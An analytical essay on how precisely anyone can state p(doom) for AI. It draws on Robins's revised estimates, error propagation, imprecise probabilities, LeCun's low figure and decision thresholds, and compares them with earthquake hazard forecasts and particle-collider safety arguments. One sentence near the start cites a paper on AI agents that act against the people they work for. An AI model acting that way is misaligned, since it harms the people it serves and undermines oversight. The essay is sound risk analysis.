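A year later, in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) gave his earlier figure as 3.38%, not 2.76%. He had updated the first post on 23 June 2025, eleven days after publishing it. After reading an Anthropic paper on AI agents that act against the people they work for, he had cut his probability that AGI would be aligned by default from 40% to 15%. This raised the flowchart's result to about 37.5%, which he multiplied by 0.09 to get 3.38%.

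In the 2026 version he changed three of the nine probabilities. He lowered the chance that AGI isn't coming soon from 15% to 5%, and the chance that intelligence yields moral goodness from 30% to 15%. He also raised the chance that people would notice and stop a misaligned AGI, from 20% to 30%, because smaller incidents had made companies and governments pay attention. Together these changes raised the flowchart's result from 37.5% to 42.22%.

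He then made a larger change by dropping two of the three factors and averaging instead of multiplying. Past prophecies of doom now seemed to him the wrong reference class, because few came from leading experts in the relevant field. He also decided that he had been naive to find the silence of developers and officials reassuring. He kept the superforecasters, giving 60% of the weight to their median of 0.88% and 40% to his own 42.22%. Their median was for an AI event that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, so he was averaging the probabilities of two different events.

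Under the old method, the new flowchart result would have given 3.8%. Under the new method, the old flowchart result would have given 15.5%. What Robins learned about AI in that year therefore explains at most about two of the fourteen points between 3.38% and 17.42%, and the rest comes from the change of method. He says much the same himself. He also calls the 60% weight "largely arbitrary" and mentions that he could have averaged on a logarithmic scale. These are the results of some other choices he could have made:

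| How to combine 42.22% and 0.88% | Result |
|---|---|
| 50% weight on superforecasters | 22% |
| 60% weight on superforecasters (Robins's choice) | 17% |
| 80% weight on superforecasters | 9% |
| 60% weight, averaging the logarithms of the odds | 5% |

Raising the weight from 60% to 61% changes the answer by 0.41 percentage points. The final "2" in 17.42% would mean something only if Robins had a reason to prefer a weight of 60% to one of 60.03%.

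The digits are still useful in the calculations. Because Robins published them, a reader can repeat each step, find the mistake with the Bayes factors and work out how much it mattered. That would be impossible if he had written only "roughly one in six". But the headline figure doesn't need them, and "somewhere between 5% and 20%" would have described his conclusion better. He warned of wide error bars in both directions, though not in the title.

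### Six steps, each slightly wrong

A p(doom) calculated by multiplying the probabilities of several steps can be much less certain than any one of them. Carlsmith's six premises multiply to about 5%. Six steps with a probability of about 61% each would give the same product. If each figure could be too high or too low by a factor of 1.3, each step's probability lies between about 47% and 79%, which is not an unusual amount of doubt for questions like these.

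If all six errors lean the same way, they multiply:

1.3⁶ ≈ 4.8

The product could then be as low as 1% (5% divided by 4.8) or as high as 24% (5% multiplied by 4.8).

If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, and they will partly cancel. On a logarithmic scale, the typical size of six independent errors added together is √6 times the size of one, rather than six times:

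1.3^√6 ≈ 1.9

This gives a range of about 2.6% to 9.5%. If the factor of 1.3 is one standard deviation, that range covers only about two-thirds of the possibilities, and a 95% range would run from about 1.4% to 18%.

Real errors probably fall between the two cases, since one person's mistakes about related steps tend to be in the same direction. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5, the one-standard-deviation range would be about 1.5% to 17%.

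Even in the best case, then, the product of the six probabilities barely supports one digit. A forecaster who got 5% could not confidently rule out 3% or 9%, and the difference between 5% and 5.1% would be meaningless. The calculation also assumes that these are the right six steps, and for very small probabilities that kind of model error can matter more than all the other errors.

### Ways of stating less

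A forecaster can give a number without implying false precision. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at about 1 in 10 over the next hundred years. He asked readers to treat his estimates as showing the right order of magnitude, meaning the right power of ten, and said that each could easily be three times too high or too low. For AI, that gives a range of about 3% to 30%. Rounding to the nearest power of ten allows about the same error, because the square root of ten is about 3.2.

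The main objection to Ord's margin is that it is too narrow for the evidence. He applied the same factor of three to every risk in his table, although astronomers have counted asteroids and there is no comparable data for superintelligence. The tournament's AI experts and superforecasters gave median estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 that differed by a factor of eight, and individual estimates varied more widely. Rounding to powers of ten is also too coarse at the top of the scale, where the next step above 1 in 10 is certainty. It can also push nearly equal estimates far apart, since 3% rounds to 1 in 100 and 3.3% rounds to 1 in 10.

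A plain range avoids the boundary. According to Scribner, Hinton says 10% to 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said 10% to 25%. Neither range comes with an explanation of what it covers, and neither did the USGS's "± 0.1". Hinton might mean that he would be surprised by a good argument for 5%, or that his guess varies from week to week. He calls such estimates wild guesses, but the top of his range is only twice the bottom, which seems narrow for a wild guess.

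Some philosophers interpret ranges more literally. They hold that when evidence is thin, a rational person has a set of credences, such as every value from 1% to 20%, rather than a single one. This set is called an imprecise probability. Alexander would assign 50% to both coins in his example. With imprecise probabilities, the fair coin still gets exactly 50%, but the coin with an unknown bias gets a range, which reflects how little you know about it.

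The philosopher Adam Elga has argued instead that rational credences should be sharp, meaning that each should be a single number. Suppose your credence in an earthquake is the whole range from 20% to 80%. Someone offers you a bet that pays you $15 if the earthquake happens and costs you $10 if it doesn't. Whatever you answer, she then offers you the reverse bet, which costs you $10 if it happens and pays you $15 if it doesn't. Taking both bets would earn you $5 either way. Anyone with a sharp credence will accept at least one of them, because the first is favourable above 40% and the second is favourable below 60%. But your range includes values at which the first bet is unfavourable and others at which the second is. If that is enough to make refusing each bet reasonable, you may refuse both and forgo a certain $5.

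A defender of ranges can reply that if you know both bets are coming, you should plan to take both. That is sensible advice, but it is a rule for choosing that doesn't follow from the range alone. Elga's argument is therefore good evidence that an imprecise probability needs a rule for acting on it, but weaker evidence that the range misdescribes what you believe. Requiring everyone's p(doom) to be a single number also has an odd consequence, because there must then be a fact about whether yours is 17.42% or 17.43%, even if nothing you know or do distinguishes the two.

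Another problem with very wide ranges is that evidence may not narrow them. Suppose you refuse to rule out any starting opinion about the second coin, including those that evidence would barely change. After ten heads in a row, some of these opinions will still put the chance of heads close to 0%, and others close to 100%. Someone who says that p(doom) could be anything at all will also find it hard to learn from evidence, however modest the claim may sound.

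A second-order probability is a probability distribution over probabilities. It assigns a likelihood to each value in a range instead of treating them all alike, and it can narrow as evidence arrives. It also determines how far your estimate should move when you later learn something new. The usual objection is that a single bet depends only on the distribution's average, and Friedman and colleagues rely on this when they replace a band with its midpoint.

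It can also expose a number that doesn't fit its own error bars. When Robins put his p(doom) at about 3%, his 95% range ran from 0.1% to 80% or 90%. If you draw a bell curve over that range on a logarithmic scale of odds, taking the top as 85%, the average comes out at about 18%. A distribution of another shape could have the same range and an average of 3%, but nearly all of it would have to lie close to the bottom. Either his best estimate was too low for someone so uncertain, or he was less uncertain than he said. (The 18% is close to his later 17.42%, but only by coincidence.)

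The harder objection for AI is that it's unclear what the distribution would describe. A seismologist's distribution can cover the possible long-run rates of earthquakes on a fault, but AI catastrophes have no comparable rate. So a forecaster who says there is "a 30% chance that the true risk is above 10%" still has to explain what "the true risk" means. A full distribution also requires the forecaster to guess many more numbers than a single estimate does.

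In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) accepts that expert judgment may be the best evidence available about an AI catastrophe, but points out that governments don't have to ask experts for probabilities. He recommends that they also use other tools for describing uncertainty.

### Two forecasts for the Nankai Trough

Japan's government recently stopped giving a single probability for the country's most feared earthquake, one on the Nankai Trough, which runs for about 800 kilometres along the Pacific coast. The trough has produced at least nine great earthquakes since 684, generally 100 to 150 years apart and most recently in 1946. In January 2025 the government's Earthquake Research Committee raised its estimate of the chance of a magnitude 8 to 9 earthquake there within thirty years from 74–81% to 75–82%, as AFP (2025) reported. Its headline figure was "about 80%".

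The committee calculated this with a method it used for no other earthquake. The method, called the time-predictable model, assumes that a bigger earthquake releases more strain, so the next one takes longer to come. The committee judged the size of past earthquakes by how far each had lifted the harbour at Murotsu, a port in western Japan. Measurements exist for only three earthquakes, in 1707, 1854 and 1946.

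Researchers then found that the harbour measurements contained errors. On 26 September 2025 the committee replaced the single figure with two:

| Model | Chance within thirty years |
|---|---|
| Uses the harbour measurements, allowing for their errors | About 60% to 90% or higher |
| Uses only the dates of past earthquakes, as for other ocean trenches | 20% to 50% |

Jiji Press's *Japan Revises Nankai Trough Megaquake Probability* (2025) gave the top of the first range as "94.5 pct or higher", which is oddly precise for an open-ended figure. A committee draft from the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion describes both ranges as 70% credible intervals. If a model is right, the probability it estimates has a 70% chance of lying inside its range.

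The committee could not say which model was scientifically better, so it published both. Science Japan's *Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025) warns against merging their ranges into "20% to 90% or higher". The merged range would look like the result of one very uncertain calculation rather than two that disagree. It would also include 55%, which is in neither model's range.

The two kinds of model already disagreed when the committee used them in 2013, according to the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's overview of the revision, *南海トラフの地震活動の長期評価（第二版一部改訂）について* (2025). The time-predictable model gave 60% to 70%, and the model that used only the dates gave 10% to 30%. The committee hadn't found the time-predictable model better then either, but it followed its earlier practice and put only the higher figure in the main text. It put the lower figure in the explanatory notes and didn't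 update it each year as it did the higher one. The public figure was precise to within a few points largely because it left out the second model.

Because two ranges were published, local officials had to decide what to tell people. The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *南海トラフの地震活動の長期評価（第二版一部改訂）のポイント*, a summary of the main points, strongly recommends that they begin with a rank instead of a number. The committee sorts ocean-trench earthquakes into three ranks, and the highest begins at 26%. It gives the Nankai Trough the highest rank under both models, although the lower range extends down to 20%. If officials need a number, the summary advises them to stress the higher range, because people should act when in doubt. That advice is about safety and isn't evidence for either model.

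Some officials in the areas at risk were reportedly confused by the change, understandably, because the danger itself was the same as before. But they now know that the estimate depends heavily on three measurements of a harbour, which the figure "about 80%" did not show.

Robins could report his p(doom) in the same way. His own reasoning gives 42% and the superforecasters give 0.9%, but his average of 17.42% doesn't show how far apart those estimates are. A reader who sees both figures and would give the superforecasters 90% of the weight can calculate her own estimate, about 5%, without first having to separate his average into its parts.

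## When a very small probability can be believed

One of the lowest p(doom) figures is less than 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. It is usually attributed to Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award in computer science and was Meta's chief AI scientist before he founded AMI Labs. Critics of p(doom) mostly attack high figures such as Hubinger's, but a very low one needs support too, because whoever gives it is at least 99.99% sure that AI won't destroy humanity.

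### LeCun's exact words

LeCun may never have given that number. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* reports that he puts the chance below 0.01%, "or less likely than an asteroid wiping us out", but doesn't quote him. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, repeats the asteroid comparison in its *List of p(doom) values*, also without quoting him.

The percentage also doesn't match the comparison. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites an expert estimate of about one in a billion a year for a large asteroid impact, or about 1 in 10 million over a century. Someone who thinks AI is less dangerous than that this century should give a probability below 0.00001%, a thousand times lower than the figure in the lists.

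The words journalists quote are vaguer. Scribner reports that LeCun called any estimate a wild guess and doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". A person who gave nuclear holocaust a 2% chance could agree with that and still have a p(doom) of 0.2%. The headline of Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, describes how worried he is and doesn't give a probability. On LessWrong, a reader of *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* asked whether LeCun had ever put the risk below 0.1%. The reader knew LeCun had called a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump to vastly superhuman AI, "utterly impossible", but took his overall position to be that the problem looks manageable and that we can reconsider if things get worse.

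So the 0.01% is probably a number other people put on LeCun's optimism. Someone could still hold that estimate, but what would justify a number that small?

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues ask what you should believe after reading a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. The report can only give the chance on the assumption that its own argument is sound. You also have to allow for a mistake:

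P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

X means that the catastrophe happens, and A means that the argument is sound. P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, which is the report's one in a billion. Suppose the argument looks solid and has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Suppose also that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is still only 1 in 1,000. Then:

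P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and 99.9% of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. If the same argument had given a figure of one in a trillion, or even zero, the total would still be about one in a million.

The correction hardly matters for larger probabilities. With the same two figures for error, an estimate of 10% becomes 9.99%. It matters again near 100%, where it lowers the estimate. If there is a 1% chance that the argument behind Yampolskiy's 99.999999% is unsound, and the chance of survival in that case is 50%, then the overall chance of survival is at least 0.5%, which is 500,000 times what his estimate implies.

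Ord and colleagues estimate how often scientific arguments are flawed, starting with retractions. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database, but a statistical model estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. People also make mistakes in simple arithmetic. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of cases, and about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors.

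An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations, so the chance that it is sound is

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct).

Lord Kelvin wrongly estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because his theory was incomplete. Nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory but left one form of lithium out of their model, so they expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error: one piece of software used imperial units where another required metric ones.

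These error rates are only a rough guide, because the formula uses the chance of a flaw serious enough to hide a catastrophe. Most of the rates come from medicine, and a rounding error in a journal rarely overturns the paper's conclusion. Even so, 1 in 1,000 seems a low estimate of the chance of a serious flaw in a long argument about an unfamiliar danger.

The other figure, P(X|not A), is harder to defend. If an argument for safety fails, you go back to what you would have believed without it. Someone who would have put the risk at one in a billion still gets a total of about one in a billion, so the formula doesn't raise every small number. Ord and colleagues accept this for trivial acts. Nobody can disprove that dropping a pencil will destroy the world, but no plausible mechanism connects the two, and not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world. The formula therefore raises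 estimates most when there is a plausible way for the catastrophe to happen and people are relying on an argument to rule it out.

"Probing the Improbable" also applies the formula to its own argument. Even if there is a 90% chance that the argument is wrong and readers should take the report at face value, the 10% chance that it is right raises the estimate from one in a billion to about one in 10 million.

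### Particle colliders

Their main test case was the fear that physicists might accidentally destroy the Earth. In 1999, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in New York, physicists considered whether it could produce strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into more strangelets. An influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation, a bound that took about 30 steps to derive. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, more than a million times that bound.

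The reassurance came largely from cosmic rays, which cause similar collisions throughout space without destroying the Moon or the stars. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in this reasoning. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because in a universe where planets often perish this way, only people on surviving planets would be around to discuss it. Their corrected analysis put the risk below one in a trillion a year, which is 2,000 times lower than the original limit. The experts had missed a flaw for years, the kind of error the formula allows for, but finding it did not reveal any extra danger.

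For the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, the worry was black holes. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered it in 2008 with three arguments, each of which still applies if the one before it fails:

- Several physical theories imply that such tiny black holes would evaporate almost at once.
- If they didn't evaporate, cosmic rays would have been making them on Earth for billions of years. Those could be harmless and the collider's dangerous only if black holes quickly shed their electric charge, and known physics suggests that black holes unable to evaporate couldn't do that either.
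- If they could both last and shed their charge, any that could swallow the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, very dense stars that astronomers can see have survived.

Giddings and Mangano published no probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano gave one of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. That number can only describe the risk if the physics is right, and nobody could be sure that the chance of the physics being wrong is that small.

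Three arguments provide much more security than one. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a billion. But all three arguments draw on current theories of gravity. If there is a 1 in 100,000 chance of a mistake that would undermine all of them, the chance that they all fail is at least 1 in 100,000. Adding more arguments based on the same theories can't reduce it below that.

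Ord and colleagues were still not satisfied. Suppose we would tolerate a collider whose expected death toll was 1,000. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the risk had to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%, and they thought it too bold to assume this without a further argument. Critics could reasonably answer that it is just as hard to justify a figure above 0.15%. The calculation shows that the safety case was incomplete, and is not evidence that the collider was dangerous. (The collider has now run for years without harm, which is what we would expect to see whether the risk was one in a million or 10⁻⁴⁰.)

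### The Yucca Mountain hazard study

Seismologists met the same problem at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US government planned to bury nuclear waste. In 1998 several dozen scientists, engineers and analysts completed a three-year study of how strongly earthquakes might shake the site. Analysts later extended its results to shaking with a 1 in 100 million chance per year, which is a 1 in 10,000 chance over the repository's planned life of 10,000 years. Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues (2013), in *Extreme Ground Motions and Yucca Mountain*, give the results for rock at the depth of the tunnels:

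| Chance per year | Peak acceleration | Peak velocity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 3 g | 3 m/s |
| 1 in 10 million | 6 g | 6.5 m/s |
| 1 in 100 million | 11 g | 13 m/s |

In a collection of more than 100,000 earthquake recordings, the highest acceleration was 2.4 g and the highest velocity was 3.2 metres per second. A 2008 earthquake in Japan, which the collection left out, reached 4 g. Most qualified seismologists considered the upper figures in the table "physically unrealizable".

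It can make sense to estimate what happens once in 100 million years at a mountain that is only about 10 million years old, because the calculation combines two less extreme probabilities. A magnitude 6.5 to 7 earthquake occurs on the main nearby faults about once in 50,000 to 100,000 years. Shaking with a 1 in 100 million chance per year is therefore roughly the worst shaking in 1,000 to 2,000 such earthquakes.

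The trouble came from the study's assumption that shaking from a given earthquake follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with no upper limit. Each standard deviation above the median typically multiplies the shaking by 1.5 to 2. If the factor is 2, the worst case in 1,000 is more than eight times the median, and rarer cases are stronger still, whether or not rock can transmit such shaking. Disagreement among the experts further raised the estimated probability of extreme shaking, because those who allowed for the most variation had the greatest influence on the estimates for the rarest events.

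The Department of Energy then funded a five-year, $5 million research programme to find out what limits the shaking. Some of the researchers looked for a physical limit by simulating an earthquake that released nearly all the stress on the fault beside the mountain. It moved the ground surface by 15 metres, more than twice as far as any known earthquake of that type. *Physical limits on ground motion at Yucca Mountain* (2007) reports a maximum horizontal velocity of 3.6 metres per second at the repository. Rock can't carry much more than that because it starts to deform permanently, which uses up the energy. About 20 scientists ran their own computer programs on simplified versions of the same earthquake and got similar answers.

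Further evidence came from gas bubbles that formed in the mountain's volcanic rock as it cooled 12.8 million years ago. *Peak Ground Velocities for Seismic Events at Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2005) describes how the waste project's engineers crushed large samples of the rock and simulated the damage. Strong shaking would have cracked or collapsed the bubbles, but they are intact, so Hanks and colleagues think it unlikely that the rock has ever moved faster than 1 to 2 metres per second.

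On the mountain's west face, boulders balance on narrow bases, and some have probably stood like that for more than 50,000 years. Researchers simulated 16 examples of shaking that, by the 1998 study's estimate, occurs about once in 100,000 years. In 13 of the simulations, most or all of the nine formations tested toppled. The boulders' survival therefore seems to contradict the estimate, but their ages are uncertain. If they have been precarious for only 15,000 years, the youngest plausible age, their survival is consistent with it.

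Hanks and colleagues concluded that the 1998 study "significantly overstates the seismic hazard", for fairly common shaking as well as for the rarest. The evidence from the rock justified a limit, but they rejected simply cutting off the curve at two or three standard deviations because no analysis supported stopping there.

### Whether 1% is a sensible minimum

At Yucca Mountain, experts overestimated rare events partly because they allowed generously for what they didn't know. Some critics think that people who worry about AI do the same. *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* objects to giving any unprecedented disaster at least a 1% or 5% chance. It argues that probabilities in large systems tend to approach 0 or 1. For example, the chance that 20 coins all land heads is less than one in a million, and for 40 coins it is less than one in a trillion. The essay adds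 that past scientific and industrial revolutions slowed down long before they produced anything like superintelligence.

The coins are a good reply to anyone who refuses on principle to give a probability below 1%, and so are lotteries, which nobody could run without reliable probabilities of one in a million or less. But the one-in-a-trillion figure depends on the coins being fair and independent. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all of them have two heads, the chance of 40 heads is about 1 in 1,000, for the same reason that the one-in-a-billion report became one in a million. The essay's claim about large systems also allows for probabilities near 1 as well as near 0. If you are 95% sure that AI belongs with the systems near 0 and 5% sure that it belongs with those near 1, your p(doom) is about 5%.

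One reader of the essay, who placed himself in the "low percent" camp, got his figure by adding up small probabilities for several specific scenarios, such as training an AI towards the wrong goal or a malicious person building a destructive system. He was reluctant to give any of them zero, and wondered whether he had real arguments for each one. If each scenario gets a minimum probability just to avoid writing zero, the total depends on how many scenarios you list. Ten independent scenarios at 1% each give nearly 10%. Carlsmith warned about the opposite problem, in which adding more premises lowers the product.

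Defaults also appear in arguments about when AI will arrive. *The basic argument for AI safety* proposes that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. A reader replied that the starting probability for any one decade should be far below 1%, and that there was little or no evidence to raise it. The claim about evidence is hard to maintain now that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem. The point about the starting probability is a fair challenge, because "we can't be certain it won't happen" is also true of events with a one in a billion chance.

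The philosopher David Thorstad calls this move the "nontrivial probability gambit". Someone gives a strong and implausible claim a modest-sounding probability such as 1%, offers no new evidence, and relies on the high stakes to make even that probability matter. He was criticizing this move as applied to the "time of perils", the hypothesis that extinction risk is high now but will become very low, and stay low, if humanity survives the next few centuries. If that is true, preventing extinction now protects an enormous future. Thorstad wants people to argue for such a claim at length before they give it a substantial probability.

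Richard Yetter Chappell, the philosopher he was criticising, replied that his 1% only illustrated how expected values work. He added that people disagree about which claims are implausible, so neither side can treat its own starting point as the default and leave the other to prove its case. That seems right, and it applies to tiny numbers too, since giving the time of perils a one in a quadrillion chance is also a very strong claim.

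The most useful replies gave reasons for treating the time of perils differently from a mock hypothesis, the "time of carols", in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to carols. One participant in the debate pointed out that people want to avoid disasters and will work to reduce them, whereas hardly anyone wants a time of carols, and that a time of perils could come about in far more ways. Thorstad had asked for an argument of this kind, and it doesn't depend on a minimum probability of 1%.

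The dispute may matter less for AI than it seems, because most published estimates are well above the level at which it arises. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this point against people who dismiss AI risk as "Pascal's mugging", an appeal to tiny chances of enormous losses. But this can't settle the matter for someone who suspects the estimates are high only because forecasters dislike small numbers.

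### What could support a tiny number for AI

A long record can support a small probability without any theory. As a rule of thumb, if an event hasn't happened in *n* years, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, a constant yearly chance above about 3/*n*. Bubbles at Yucca Mountain have stayed intact for twelve million years, so the chance of shaking strong enough to break them is at most about 1 in 4 million a year. Researchers have worked on AI for only about seventy years, so the same rule gives an upper limit of about 4% on the yearly chance of extinction, even if we count the primitive programs of the 1950s as comparable to today's. Our survival is also weaker evidence than the intact bubbles because, as Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out, nobody would be left to observe an extinction, whereas geologists could have observed broken bubbles.

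A physical limit would be better. The closest equivalent for AI is the weakness of present systems. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as Scribner summarises it, judged them incapable of causing humanity to lose control. That is a good reason for a very low estimate for the next few months. But AI systems improve every few months, whereas rock in Nevada will be about as strong in 10,000 years as it is now. The diminishing returns described in the essay on low probabilities might slow that improvement, but nobody has shown that progress would stop before AI became dangerous.

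That leaves independent arguments, and LeCun has offered several. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he said in Seoul in October 2026 that AI advances gradually in many separate fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and rule us. He also said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft, and that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers.

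Suppose that any one of these three arguments would keep us safe if it were sound, and that each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If they fail independently, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%. If the chance of catastrophe in that case is 10%, the overall chance is 0.01%. That is the figure the lists give for LeCun, and he could reach it without being unusually confident about anything.

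But the three arguments probably don't fail independently. If AI improved suddenly, governments would have less time to write safety standards, and fine-tuning that worked on weaker models might not work on much stronger ones. Suppose that once the first argument fails, each of the others has a 50% chance of failing too. All three then fail 2.5% of the time (10% × 50% × 50%), and the total rises to 0.25%, close to the superforecasters' 0.38%. To defend 0.01%, LeCun would have to show that safety standards and fine-tuning would still work if he were wrong about gradual progress.

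## What a decision needs from the number

LeCun's arguments could support a p(doom) of 0.01% or 0.25%, depending on how independent they are. Whether the difference matters depends on what someone would do with the number, a question Harford asked about forecasts in general. Earthquake planners can work out how much precision they need by comparing an action's cost with what it would save. The same comparison works for AI, but its inputs are much harder to estimate.

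### The decision threshold

Suppose a disaster has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*. You can take an action that costs *C* and removes a share *r* of the loss. If you do nothing, your expected loss is *pL*. If you act, you pay *C* for certain and still expect to lose *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. Acting is better when

C + p(1 − r)L < pL,

which simplifies to

p > C/(rL).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the probability above which an action is worth its cost. In *Cost–benefit analyses to assess the potential of Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, Douglas and Azarbakht (2020) write the same rule as a ratio. They multiply the probability by the loss avoided, divide by the cost, and recommend the action if the result is above 1.

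USGS has estimated the damage from a magnitude 7 earthquake on the Hayward fault. According to *The Fault Beneath Silicon Valley*, it would kill about 800 people and cause more than $82 billion in property damage and lost business. Suppose a programme to strengthen buildings would cost $410 million and prevent a tenth of the financial loss. The threshold is then

$410 million / (0.1 × $82 billion) = 5%.

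USGS gave the Hayward–Rodgers Creek system a 33% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or greater in the thirty years from 2014. The chance of a magnitude 7 is lower, but the programme is worthwhile if that chance is at least 5%, and counting the lives saved would lower the threshold. A city can therefore approve the programme without knowing whether the chance is 15% or 30%. It would need to know whether the chance was 1% or 10%, because the programme is worthwhile only at 10%. If the programme cost $41 million instead, the threshold would be 0.5%, and the programme would be worthwhile at either 1% or 10%.

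For AI, it is easier to think of *r* as the share of the probability that a policy removes, which gives the same formula. Suppose we count only people alive today and value each life at $1 million, far below the figure US regulators use. The loss from extinction is then about $8 quadrillion. These are the thresholds for three imaginary policies:

| Policy | Cost | Share of risk removed | Threshold | At 1% | At 10% |
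|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | $100 billion | 1% | 0.125% | Worth it | Worth it |
| A pause that works fairly well | $100 trillion | 25% | 5% | Not worth it | Worth it |
| A pause that mostly fails | $100 trillion | 5% | 25% | Not worth it | Not worth it |

People with p(doom)s of 1% and 10% should agree about the research and about the ineffective pause. They disagree only about the pause that works, and whether that pause is justified depends as much on *r* as on *p*. If restrictions on AI would increase the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor claim, *r* is negative and no p(doom) is high enough to justify them. Engineers can estimate *r* for a retrofit by shaking a model of the building, but nobody has a comparable test for a pause.

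### How much risk vast wealth is worth

The formula also treats every dollar as equally valuable, which is a poor assumption when AI might make everyone enormously rich or kill everyone. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) measures welfare instead of dollars. It finds that a planner acting for all of humanity would pay a great deal to reduce even a low risk of extinction. If the planner couldn't reduce the risk to zero, it might be better not to build AI that can replace all human labour.

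Their result depends on how quickly extra wealth stops improving people's lives, as a much simpler version of the calculation shows. If we measure consumption in multiples of bare subsistence, and it is now 10, then welfare on the most cautious of their four settings is 1 − 1/consumption, or 0.9. Unlimited wealth could never raise it above 1, and extinction would reduce it to 0, so building the AI is a good gamble only if p(doom) is below 10%. If welfare is instead the natural logarithm of consumption, it has no upper limit. Making everyone a thousand times richer would raise it from 2.3 to 9.2, and the gamble would look good at any p(doom) below 75%.

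Two people who both put the risk at 20% could therefore disagree about whether to build the AI, and a better estimate of the risk wouldn't resolve their disagreement. Growiec and Prettner prefer the cautious settings because most studies of how individuals treat risk support them. But they warn that attitudes to ordinary risks may not carry over to extinction. They also expect a few political leaders and company chiefs to make the decision, and suspect that such people are unusually willing to take risks.

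### Building codes

American building codes have long started from maps of the shaking that each place has a 2% chance of exceeding in fifty years. At a constant rate, the recurrence interval *T* for such shaking satisfies

1 − exp(−50/T) = 0.02,

so *T* = −50/ln(0.98), or about 2,475 years. Older codes used a 10% chance in fifty years, which gives about 475 years. (Newer American codes adjust the maps so that a typical new building has about a 1% chance of collapsing in fifty years.)

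The figure of 2,475 years is calculated from two round numbers, a 2% chance over 50 years, so its four digits don't reflect a precise measurement. Fifty years is roughly the working life of a building, and committees chose 2% as a standard for the whole country rather than calculating a threshold for each building. Nobody has observed one site for 2,475 years to check whether the mapped shaking is right.

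Engineers can tolerate this because the strength a building needs changes much less than the probability does. Douglas and Azarbakht note that the yearly frequency of shaking stronger than *y* is typically proportional to *y*^−k, with *k* between 1.5 and 2.5 for much of Europe. If the true frequency is twice the estimate, the design level should be raised by a factor of 2^(1/k), or between 32% and 59%. That is a serious error, but it is much smaller than the error in the probability, and engineers already allow some margin for weak materials and bad workmanship.

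A single standard also ignores differences in *L*. San Francisco has strict rules for hospitals and schools, but as recently as 2019 a fifty-storey tower downtown had to meet only the same strength requirement as a five-storey building. Under the formula, the tower should have a lower threshold if its collapse would do much more harm per dollar spent on strengthening, for instance by closing surrounding streets for months.

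Cost–benefit studies of earthquake protection give mixed results. In one review that Douglas and Azarbakht cite, the ratio of benefit to cost ranged from 0.08 to 15.6 across eight studies, with an average of 3. Extensive retrofitting often costs more than it is worth, except for the weakest buildings and those with many occupants. A rough earthquake probability is enough to decide that even strapping down a water heater is not worth the trouble in Chicago, though it may be where earthquakes are common.

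### L'Aquila and short-term forecasts

Earthquakes cluster, so a burst of small ones raises the chance of a large one, but that chance can still be low after a huge increase. If a town normally has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a destructive earthquake in a given week, a hundredfold increase makes it 1 in 1,000. Douglas and Azarbakht report increases of up to a thousandfold before large earthquakes, but the probability of damaging shaking in the following days or weeks generally stays below 5%. The daily probability is often below 1% (Azarbakht and Douglas, 2022, *Decision support system for community earthquake drills*).

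Small earthquakes had shaken the Italian city of L'Aquila for about three months by late March 2009, when a civil protection official told a television reporter that there was no danger because the tremors were releasing energy. On 6 April a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people. In 2012 a court convicted the official and six scientists of manslaughter, finding that they had given residents incomplete and contradictory information. An appeal court acquitted the scientists two years later and shortened the official's sentence.

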